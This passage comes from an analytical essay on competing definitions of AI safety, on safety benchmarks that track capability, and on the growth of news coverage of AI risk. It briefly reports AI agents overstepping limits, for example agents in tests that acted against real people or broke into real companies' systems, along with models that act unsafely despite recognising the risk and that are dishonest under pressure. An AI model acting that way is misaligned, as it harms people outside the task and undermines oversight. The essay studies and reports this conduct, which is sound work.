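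The difference affects how test results should be interpreted. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one harmful request in a thousand. That failure rate might be acceptable if people made such requests rarely and by accident, but an attacker can keep asking. If every attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real attacker would probably do better by learning from each refusal.

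A system can be safe but not secure, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a driverless car that drives well but is open to hackers, and a medical system that protects its data but gives biased results. A security failure can also cause a safety failure, as when a hacker takes over the car and crashes it. Making a model's workings more transparent helps engineers find faults, but it may also reveal weaknesses to attackers.

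Governments use "AI security" in a different sense from Lin and colleagues, who define a security problem as one involving an asset, an adversary and a weakness that the adversary can exploit. Their asset is the AI system itself, including its data and the computers it runs on, whereas Kyle was talking about protecting Britain. The fraudster's email can fall outside both of Lin and colleagues' definitions, but it clearly concerns the AI Security Institute, which has a team for criminal misuse.

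Loss of control doesn't fit the distinction neatly either. Lin and colleagues would count it under safety, because no person intends the harm, but overseers need security methods to guard against it. The British institute has experienced this directly. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents that "took sustained action against real people" during a cybersecurity test, although nobody had asked them to.

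Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It appears in the ordinary terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security, and readers infer the meaning from context. When 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, covered the British institute's work in December 2026, it used a name that could mean either "AI Safety Institute" or "AI Security Institute". The translated name therefore doesn't show the change that Kyle announced in Munich.

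Official Chinese has the same ambiguity. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger *anquan* supervision of AI. The word covers both "safety" and "security", so an English translator has to choose one or write both. English readers who see "safety" may think Chinese officials share the worries of alignment researchers, but if they see "security" they may think the officials care only about hackers and threats to the state. China signed both the Bletchley and the Paris declarations, and the Paris text lists "safe" and "secure" as separate qualities that AI should have, so a Chinese translator has to find a second word for one of them.

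## Where the four views part

People who define AI safety differently can still agree about a particular failure. The table shows how a typical holder of each view would probably respond to six cases. The agent in the fourth row resembles the Anthropic models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026, and the other five cases are hypothetical.

| Does AI safety cover it? | Behaves-as-intended view | Catastrophe view | All-harms view | Security view |
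|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car misjudges a pedestrian | Yes | No | Yes | Only if someone hacked the car |
| A hiring model ranks women lower | If the employer didn't want that | No | Yes | No |
| A criminal writes phishing emails with a chatbot | If its makers meant it to refuse | Only as part of something much larger | Yes | Yes |
| An agent under test enters a real company's systems | Yes | Yes, as a warning | Yes | Yes |
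| A companion chatbot worsens a teenager's distress | If its makers would call that a fault | No | Yes | No |
| A future system escapes human control | Yes | Yes, above all | Yes | Yes in Britain, unclear in the United States |

Everyone agrees the pedestrian's death is important. People who hold the catastrophe view leave it out of AI safety because carmakers and crash investigators already know how to learn from a crash. On the security view, whether the death counts as a safety problem depends on its cause. Lin and colleagues call it a safety problem if a car misreads the road in a sudden downpour and a security problem if a hacker disables the brakes.

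The hiring model is hard to classify under the behaves-as-intended view because the answer depends on what the company using it wanted. Suppose a company trains a model on ten years of its own decisions, and its managers mostly hired men. Training rewards the model for predicting those decisions, so it learns to mark women down. The model has failed if the company wanted the best engineers, but it works if the company wanted more of the people it used to hire. Lin and colleagues count bias as a safety problem. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness but set it aside as a different kind of problem from accidents.

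Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who criticized the British institute for dropping its focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Someone with the security view can reply that many countries already have officials who enforce laws against discrimination in hiring.

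Lin and colleagues would count the fraudster's phishing email as a security problem only if the criminal had to persuade the chatbot to bypass its safeguards, but governments include it either way. Someone who holds the catastrophe view would be interested if the email were the first step in an attack on a power grid.

Everyone counts an agent entering a company's systems as a safety problem, but they would respond differently. An engineer might start by fixing the network settings that let the agent reach the internet. A security official would want to know what the agent took and whether a criminal could repeat the attack. Someone who fears loss of control would ask why the agent kept going, because better network settings won't help with a system that looks for ways around them.

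A companion chatbot acts as a friend or partner. If its makers rewarded it for keeping people talking, it may agree with everything a miserable teenager writes, and the teenager may feel worse and write more. The makers could call this a fault, or they could cite the increased usage as a sign of success. The catastrophe and security views both leave out this teenager, as well as the women whom the hiring model marked down, because neither case involves mass casualties or an attacker.

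Loss of control is the central case in the catastrophe view and an extreme malfunction in the behaves-as-intended view. The British institute continued its research on loss of control, but the American centre did not list the subject among its tasks.

### Would better models solve the problem anyway?

A safety problem may not need a field of its own if it shrinks whenever companies improve their models. For example, a driverless car that sees better hits fewer pedestrians, and carmakers have good reason to build one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested which safety problems are like this. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which published a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

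They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a single measure of capability. They then compared the models' order on this measure with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the correlation is 0.8.

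Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
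| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer (used to measure alignment) | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

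Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, which leaves plenty of room for the safetywashing that Fearnley and Habli warned about. Ren and colleagues propose to define AI safety, within machine learning, as research goals that are separable from general capability. That boundary would cut across all four views. Research on bias, jailbreaks and weapons knowledge would still count as AI safety, but much of the work that AI companies call alignment or scalable oversight would count only if it had better tests.

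The correlations are good evidence against the benchmarks but weaker evidence against the research. MT-Bench measures whether answers are the kind people like, which is little indication of whether a system would resist correction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if the dangerous failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. Yet they also call alignment theory "counterproductive" as a guide to research, which is a much larger claim than their numbers support. Even if a problem shrinks as models improve, it may not shrink fast enough.

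Better tests can separate what a model knows from how it behaves. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, or getting facts right, from honesty, or not knowingly stating falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). Ren and colleagues found a similar split in ethics, where more capable models recognised moral considerations better but did not behave better in text adventures that tested power-seeking. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that several benchmarks have found agents recognising that an action was unsafe and then doing it anyway.

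Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they used in the main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were again more strongly related to capability than to each other. Tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models differently. Scoring method was a better predictor of which tests agreed than subject matter was.

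One of their examples is BBQ, a test of bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A sexist model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their scores on reasoning tests more closely than their scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies report for a new model. A company could therefore improve the reasoning of the model behind its hiring software and appear to have made the software fairer.

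Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three safety benchmarks for agents ranked the same 18 models differently. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came top at not completing harmful tasks, with 0.89 out of 1, and bottom at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless, with 0.04. An agent gets credit on the harmful-task test for whatever it leaves undone, so an incompetent agent can look safe. Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with all these correlations. Results from seven models suggested a trade-off between two of the tests, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

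Ren and colleagues' main conclusion has held up fairly well, since a rising safety score often reflects a more capable model. Their hope of defining the field by such measurements looks less promising, because the results for bias or honesty depend heavily on the choice of test.

### Does misuse count?

The jailbreak results support the view that AI safety should include misuse. Across three kinds of jailbreak, more capable models were no better at resisting and perhaps slightly worse, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. The figure for weapons knowledge is less informative, because models that know less score as safer on that test, and capable models know more about most things. Still, a company can't expect that just making its chatbot work better will also make it harder for criminals to use.

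This shows that misuse needs separate work, but not that the same people should do it. Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that even two kinds of attack on an agent need different defences. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.94 at ignoring malicious instructions that an outsider had planted in its material, but only 0.42 at not completing harmful tasks for its own user. Accidents differ from both, because a program that deletes the wrong file isn't trying to get around its safeguards.

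Supporters of a narrow definition can add that the model often can't detect the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point when they argued that safety is not a property of the model. Supporters of a broad definition can reply that developers know some customers will be criminals, and that a person who loses their savings doesn't care whether the chatbot malfunctioned.

Part of this dispute is only about a word. The practical question is whether changes to a model reduce crime, and an experiment could answer much of it. A chatbot company could introduce stricter refusals in some randomly chosen regions first, while banks and email providers recorded fraud losses in every region. If losses fell where refusals were stricter, there would be a good case for giving the problem to developers' safety teams. If criminals switched to a model they could run themselves and losses stayed the same, the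 work would belong mainly to email providers and the police. For biological weapons, testers can't run a real-world experiment, but they can compare how far beginners get on a harmless substitute task with and without a model's help.

### How bad must the harm be?

The catastrophe and security views both exclude harms that seem too small. The UK government said in 2025 that its institute would study "the most serious risks posed by the technology", which leaves open how serious a risk has to be to be included. Safety engineers would decide by combining a harm's severity with its likelihood, but AI researchers seldom measure severity.

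*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. On a pass-or-fail test, a chatbot that insults ten users in a thousand scores the same as one that tells ten in a thousand how to overdose. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* likewise found that tests of agents rarely weight failures by severity.

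Likelihood is easier to estimate. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often people make it. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of requests for hateful content. In a collection of real conversations, those requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of the total. That works out to about one unsafe answer on self-harm and seven hateful answers per 100,000 queries. A developer with time to fix only one problem would still need to know whether one answer that encourages suicide is worse than seven that insult a minority. Most people would probably say it is, but the benchmark scores don't include that judgement.

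It also matters whether "severe" refers to the harm to each victim or to the total harm. Suppose a companion chatbot costs 100,000 teenagers the equivalent of four days of healthy life each. The total is about 1,100 years, as much as 22 people would lose by dying 50 years early. No single teenager's loss would count as a serious case, but regulators would surely investigate a driverless car that killed 22 people.

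A common scale of this kind would settle some of the dispute, because people could compare the harm from the chatbot with the harm from the car. To replace the invented four days with a measurement, researchers would have to follow teenagers who use companions and similar teenagers who don't, ideally assigning access at random. The scale would not help much with the hiring model, since the main harm to a woman who unfairly loses a job isn't to her health. It also would not persuade everyone who holds the catastrophe view, because bad weeks for teenagers, however many, don't add up to an irreversible harm.

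### Possible harms and present ones

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate treats risk, disputes the editorial. Today's harms and a future catastrophe may also be less separate than the editorial assumed. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics could make other existential risks worse. For example, if recommendation systems leave people unable to agree on basic facts, governments may find it harder to respond to a pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms but gives no probabilities, which it asks other researchers to estimate.

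The evidence for possible future harms consists only of arguments and early signs, without the victims, records and court cases that present harms leave. Researchers could look harder for the early signs. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as tests for risks that people already understood, and only two as ways of finding risks that nobody had foreseen. The case for including future harms would be much stronger if tests showed capable systems hiding their goals or resisting shutdown without any prompting, and weaker if several generations of more capable models showed no such tendency under tests they couldn't recognise. Tests can't determine how much a possible death in 2040 should count compared with an actual arrest today, so some of the disagreement would remain whatever the results.

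### Two research communities

The AI ethics and AI safety research communities also divide roughly along the line between present and future harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

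Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Their best evidence of a divide is that 83.1% of collaborations in this network stayed within one community, significantly more than in randomised versions of it.

Their other results are less striking than they first appear. They call the connection between the communities fragile because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths from safety researchers to ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4% when they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors. Well-connected people lie on most of the shortest paths in almost any network of this shape.

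They also counted how many pairs of authors could reach each other in five steps, moving from co-author to co-author. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% could, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which suggests some separation. However, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could, so ethics researchers are no closer to their own colleagues than to people in safety. Pairs of safety researchers were the best connected, at 23.6%.

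The keywords also affect the result. "AI misuse" and "jailbreaking" are on the safety list, while "deepfakes" and "disinformation" are on the ethics list, so a paper on tricking a chatbot into writing propaganda could count as safety research and a paper on the propaganda's effects as ethics research. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had both safety and ethics keywords in their work, which suggests that the communities are less closed than the 83.1% figure implies. The safety list also includes ordinary robustness and testing as well as existential risk, so the study can't show whether ethics researchers avoid people who worry about extinction in particular.

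The divide still matters to the choice of definition, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the all-harms definition partly to get these researchers to work together. Sharing a name might help, but people also choose co-authors by department, conference and funder, and a definition doesn't change those.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the catastrophe view often say that it draws attention away from harms like the hiring model's. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

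Participants were assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One of these groups read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

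| Effect of reading about existential threats | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and no less worried about harms that AI already causes. Only the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment fits the critics' claim, but it just missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In that third experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable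 of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out people's other worries. But participants could give both kinds of harm a high rating, whereas a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Reading five headlines once is also different from following the news for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions, where funding, expertise and regulators' attention are limited. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

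Researchers could test whether concern about extinction distracts institutions from present harms by comparing grants, parliamentary hearings and regulators' staffing before and after that concern rose in 2023. The critics would have a strong case if work on bias then grew more slowly than before, and most slowly where officials talked most about extinction. The British institute only partly fits their account, because ministers cited fraud, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms, to explain its move away from bias.

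## How much news coverage has grown

News organisations publish several times as many stories about the risks of AI as they did in 2022. Their coverage of AI overall has also grown several times over, and the share about risk seems to have stayed about the same or fallen.

People who say that AI safety is in the news may mean coverage of AI in general, coverage of its risks, or coverage that uses the term "AI safety". These can grow at different speeds, so a count of one is a poor guide to the others. A report on a chipmaker's profits is about AI but usually not about risk. A report on a deepfake scam is about risk, though its writer may never use the words "AI safety". A report on the Bletchley Park summit almost had to use them, because they were in the summit's name.

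### How researchers count stories

The simplest way to measure coverage is to search a news archive for a phrase and count the matches for each year. Anyone with access to the archive can repeat the search. But a search for "AI safety" will miss a story about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm, unless the journalist used those words. It will also find a story about cameras that check whether builders are wearing helmets, if the manufacturer calls them an "AI safety" product. And if the archive takes in twice as many articles this year as last, most phrases will seem to have doubled in popularity.

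The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Its human editors judge how far AI was involved in each case and combine reports of the same event into one entry. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, the resulting records are better than those of an automatic system, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and well-known cases.

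The editors' working time also affects the count. They added 109 entries from February to April 2026, and Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that some were older events they had missed, especially ones reported in other languages. They added another 148 from May to July, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). Some of this apparent growth may come from editors catching up on older events.

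The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to cover far more news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a company called Event Registry collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day relate to AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each event's articles individually, and the event takes the most common label.

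The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities, the environment, or legal rights, including labour rights and copyright. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. These definitions are close to the all-harms view. For example, a copyright lawsuit against an AI company counts, though few people who hold the catastrophe view would call it an AI safety story.

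The word "plausibly" makes the hazard category broad. In June 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as a hazard a German system that helps lifeguards notice drowning swimmers. Part of the explanation generated by the monitor's software was that the system "could plausibly lead to preventing harm". The monitor also listed an app that Mexican students had built to predict forest fires.

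The OECD monitor also counts warnings as hazards. Its nine newest entries on 2 December 2026 were three incidents and six hazards, and five of the hazards were warnings, from a British minister, a Swiss regulator, Elon Musk, the Greek prime minister and the US National Security Agency. So the count rises when prominent people talk about the dangers of AI, even if nothing has gone wrong. That is reasonable for a measure of news coverage, but the total would be misleading as a measure of harm.

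The software can also count one story several times. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD expects it to treat many later articles as new events. For example, it lists Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books as an event of 2 December 2026, months after the settlement.

### Before ChatGPT

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied 30 years of *New York Times* articles. They measured how much attention the newspaper gave AI, how optimistic the articles were, and which hopes and fears came up. They chose the *Times* because no other record of what a general audience was reading went back as far.

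*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews this study and later ones. Most researchers found that coverage of AI was positive overall, though a few saw it becoming slightly more negative. Several date the first big increase in coverage to around 2014 to 2016. In a study by Brantner and Saurwein, about 40% of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came from 2018 alone, roughly 18 times the yearly average for 1991 to 2017.

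Growth then seems to have stopped for a while, at least in some newspapers. Nguyen and Hekman studied 11 years of coverage in four British and American outlets and found that it declined after 2018, the year they suggested might have been the peak of the hype.

### The year around ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles from the six months on either side of that date from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. Eight of the sites were American, five British and five Indian. After the researchers removed duplicates, articles in other languages and pages that didn't mention AI in the text, 5,846 articles remained.

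Across the 18 sites together, the monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, about 6.4 times as many. Coverage grew roughly tenfold at the Indian sites but only tripled at BuzzFeed. The paper's abstract says that media attention "rose tenfold", which might refer to the Indian sites or to the busiest month.

Even that may be somewhat high. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from before the launch, which seems implausibly low. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google Search, and they mention signs that Google favours recent pages, though they don't think this seriously damages their results. I expect it exaggerated the growth at some sites but didn't create it, since counts from other archives show a surge at the same time.

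At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. That leaves very roughly 210 to 420 articles a month that discussed AI without mentioning it, still well above the earlier total of 132.

To measure how much of the coverage dealt with danger, Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the situations a sentence describes. For instance, it labels a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images as a "warning" with the artists as speakers. The researchers selected the labels connected with danger, such as those for deception, weapons and crime, and counted the articles that contained at least one. The fourth row of the table shows their monthly averages multiplied by their percentages.

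| | Six months before launch | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 times |
| Mentions of AI per article | 8.8 | 11.8 | 1.3 times |
| Share of articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2 times |
| Articles with danger-related language, per month | about 50 | about 377 | 7.6 times |
| Danger-related labels as a share of all labels | 1.76% | 2.19% | 1.2 times |

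The number of danger-related articles grew mostly because the sites published more about AI. If the danger-related share of AI articles had stayed at 37.7%, the sites would still have published about 317 such articles a month, so the change in share accounts for about 60 of the 327 extra articles.

Danger-related labels also rose as a share of all labels, so the language had shifted toward danger. Later articles may have mentioned AI more often, giving them more chances to include a danger word, which could explain the rise in the share of articles with one. But longer discussions of AI wouldn't on their own increase the share of labels related to danger.

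A sentence can have a danger word near "AI" without presenting AI as the danger, as in a story about software that catches fraudsters. Two people therefore read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Some of the increase came from sentences about particular misuses, such as fraud, and some from mentions of unspecified "AI risks". This is the best evidence that coverage became more alarmed in early 2023, but the study ends in May 2023, too early to show whether the change lasted.

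### The phrase "AI safety"

Counts of the phrase "AI safety" are much rougher. Making Science Public's blog post *AI safety* (2024) includes a timeline from the news database Nexis on which English-language use of the phrase "exploded" shortly after ChatGPT's launch. MarketingProfs reports on an analysis by the company Everypixel of ten years of the NOW Corpus, a collection of billions of words from online newspapers and magazines. The analysis found that use of "AI" rose steadily from 2016 until late 2022 and then surged throughout 2023, and that use of "AI safety" has "spiked since 2022".

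Neither source gives numbers, so they can't show whether use of "AI safety" grew faster than use of "AI". If journalists began using both terms six times as often, safety would be no more prominent within AI coverage than before. A researcher with access to the corpus could find out by dividing each year's count of "AI safety" by that year's count of "AI", which would also correct for growth in the corpus.

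Extending the count to 2026 would be complicated by the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Every story that named the institute in 2024 contained the phrase "AI safety", but stories that use its new name may not, so the count could fall even if journalists wrote just as much about its work. The phrase also still appears in stories about security, such as Reuters' report on the American hacking tests. To measure coverage of the subject as well as use of the phrase, someone would have to read a random sample of AI stories from each year, including stories without the phrase.

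Making Science Public distinguishes "visible" AI safety, which politicians discuss at summits, from the "invisible" work of trying to make systems safe. Counts of the phrase "AI safety" probably reflect mostly the visible kind.

### More stories, but a smaller share

The OECD's monitor covers a longer period than the study by Ryazanov and colleagues. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI events in the news. According to the monitor's website, that share has fallen.

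The number of incidents and hazards in the news can rise while their share of all AI events covered falls. Suppose newspapers cover 100 AI events in one year, and 10 of them are incidents or hazards. Three years later they cover 400, and 30 are incidents or hazards. The number has tripled, but the share has fallen from 10% to 7.5% because the other events have more than quadrupled, from 90 to 370.

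The OECD's percentage is a share of events, and one event can lead to two articles or two thousand. Suppose every event in the first year led to four articles, but by the later year incidents and hazards get ten each because editors find them more interesting, while other events still get four.

| Invented example | First year | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| AI events in the news | 100 | 400 |
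| Incidents and hazards among them | 10 | 30 |
| Share of events | 10% | 7.5% |
| Articles about incidents and hazards | 40 | 300 |
| Articles about other AI events | 360 | 1,480 |
| Share of articles | 10% | 17% |

So the share of events can fall while the share of what people read rises. This makes the OECD's result good evidence about the range of things journalists report, but weaker evidence about how prominent AI risk is in the news.

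The OECD's share of incidents and hazards also leaves out much of what people would call coverage of AI safety. The monitor has a separate category for responses to incidents, such as new laws. A story about a summit or a new way to test models usually describes neither a harm nor a specific hazard, so it adds to the total number of AI events but not to the number of incidents and hazards. If governments react to a few accidents with dozens of announcements, the share could fall because people are paying more attention to safety.

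The measured share of AI news that is about risk depends more on the definition used than on any of these changes over time. The OECD's software picks out 10 to 30 of about 1,000 AI events a day, or 1% to 3%. Ryazanov and colleagues found danger-related language in 44.8% of articles. An article about a new chatbot that quotes one worried professor can count in Ryazanov and colleagues' measure but probably not in the OECD's.

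The OECD's trend also deserves some caution because its method changed. In November 2024 the OECD began classifying events with language models instead of older machine-learning methods, and it has been reclassifying the earlier events with the new method. The change could easily account for a modest fall in share. The rise in the number of incidents is harder to explain that way, because the hand-edited AI Incident Database also shows a rise. According to Stanford HAI, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022.

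The figures suggest that the number of risk stories grew between 2022 and 2025 mainly because AI news grew overall. The early months of 2023 are a partial exception, because the use of language about danger grew faster than AI coverage as a whole.

### The count in 2026

The OECD's monitor displays a running total of incidents and hazards. The total was about 14,783 on 9 May 2026, 16,133 on 29 June and 19,565 on 2 December, an average increase of about 700 a month.

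Some of the increase may be older events that the OECD added late, so 700 is an upper estimate of the monthly news if the software didn't also remove many entries. The total grew by about 26 a day from May to June and by about 22 a day from then until December, even though coverage peaked in September 2026. This suggests that something besides the news affected the total. Between June and December, the OECD changed its description of the tool from a monitor of incidents and hazards to an "automated media discourse monitor", which is more accurate.

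The count was already rising at the start of the year. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, compared with a six-month average of 326. It links to OECD data that excludes hazards, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the 700. The OECD still says that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", but the same sentence was on its site in May, so it may not reflect what happened later in the year.

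### Which risks take up more of the coverage

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the reports, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. A theme can lose share and still get more stories. If privacy fell from 10% of 100 monthly reports to 5% of 300, for example, the number of privacy stories would still rise from 10 to 15 a month.

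*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) describes an analysis of the AI Incident Database by Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues, who used a language model to sort the database's entries by type of harm. Reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, have grown the most, to about eight times their 2022 level. Reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots, including delusions, have also risen. Reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. The researchers haven't fully validated the tool, so small differences between categories may not mean much.

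The technologies have changed too. Before 2023, the systems that came up most often included driverless cars, facial recognition and social media moderation software. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those three combined. Most deepfake incidents are misuse, so coverage has moved towards harms that fall outside the narrowest version of the view that AI safety means systems behaving as intended.

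Daniel Atherton, the editor who wrote the database's roundup, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He also thinks the reports cover only a fraction of the harm people experience. The counts alone can't distinguish more harm from more coverage, because a new kind of scam and a newspaper's new AI reporter would each add entries.

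## The view that AI and its failures became news

The simplest explanation for the growth in coverage is that journalists had more to report. AI products reached so many people that their failures became ordinary news, some of those failures were serious, and some of the scientists who had created the technology said publicly that it frightened them. On this view, editors needed no persuading to run the stories, because newspapers had a duty to cover events such as a lawsuit blaming a chatbot for a child's death.

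### More users, more failures

A year after its launch, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users. OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. In Britain, about eight in ten children and two thirds of adults use AI chatbots, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom also found that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship.

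At this scale a rare failure happens often. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them were presumably in distress for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. But suppose it made things much worse for one in 10,000 of them. That would be 120 people a week, compared with 15 when ChatGPT had 100 million users. Journalists would have eight times as many cases to find, even though the product was no more dangerous to each user.

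Readers also have more reason to care. A parent whose child talks to a chatbot will read a story about chatbots and children that only specialists would have finished in 2016. Wider use would also help explain why the share of AI news about risk has not grown, since a popular product leads to more stories about profits and new features as well as harm.

Recorded incidents have grown much more slowly than use, however. Booth reports that entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and by 55% in 2025. Yearly recorded incidents therefore slightly more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about eightfold. Perhaps the products now harm a smaller proportion of their users. Journalists also lose interest in familiar failures, such as chatbots inventing legal citations.

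### The Grok images

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users found that Grok would turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images.

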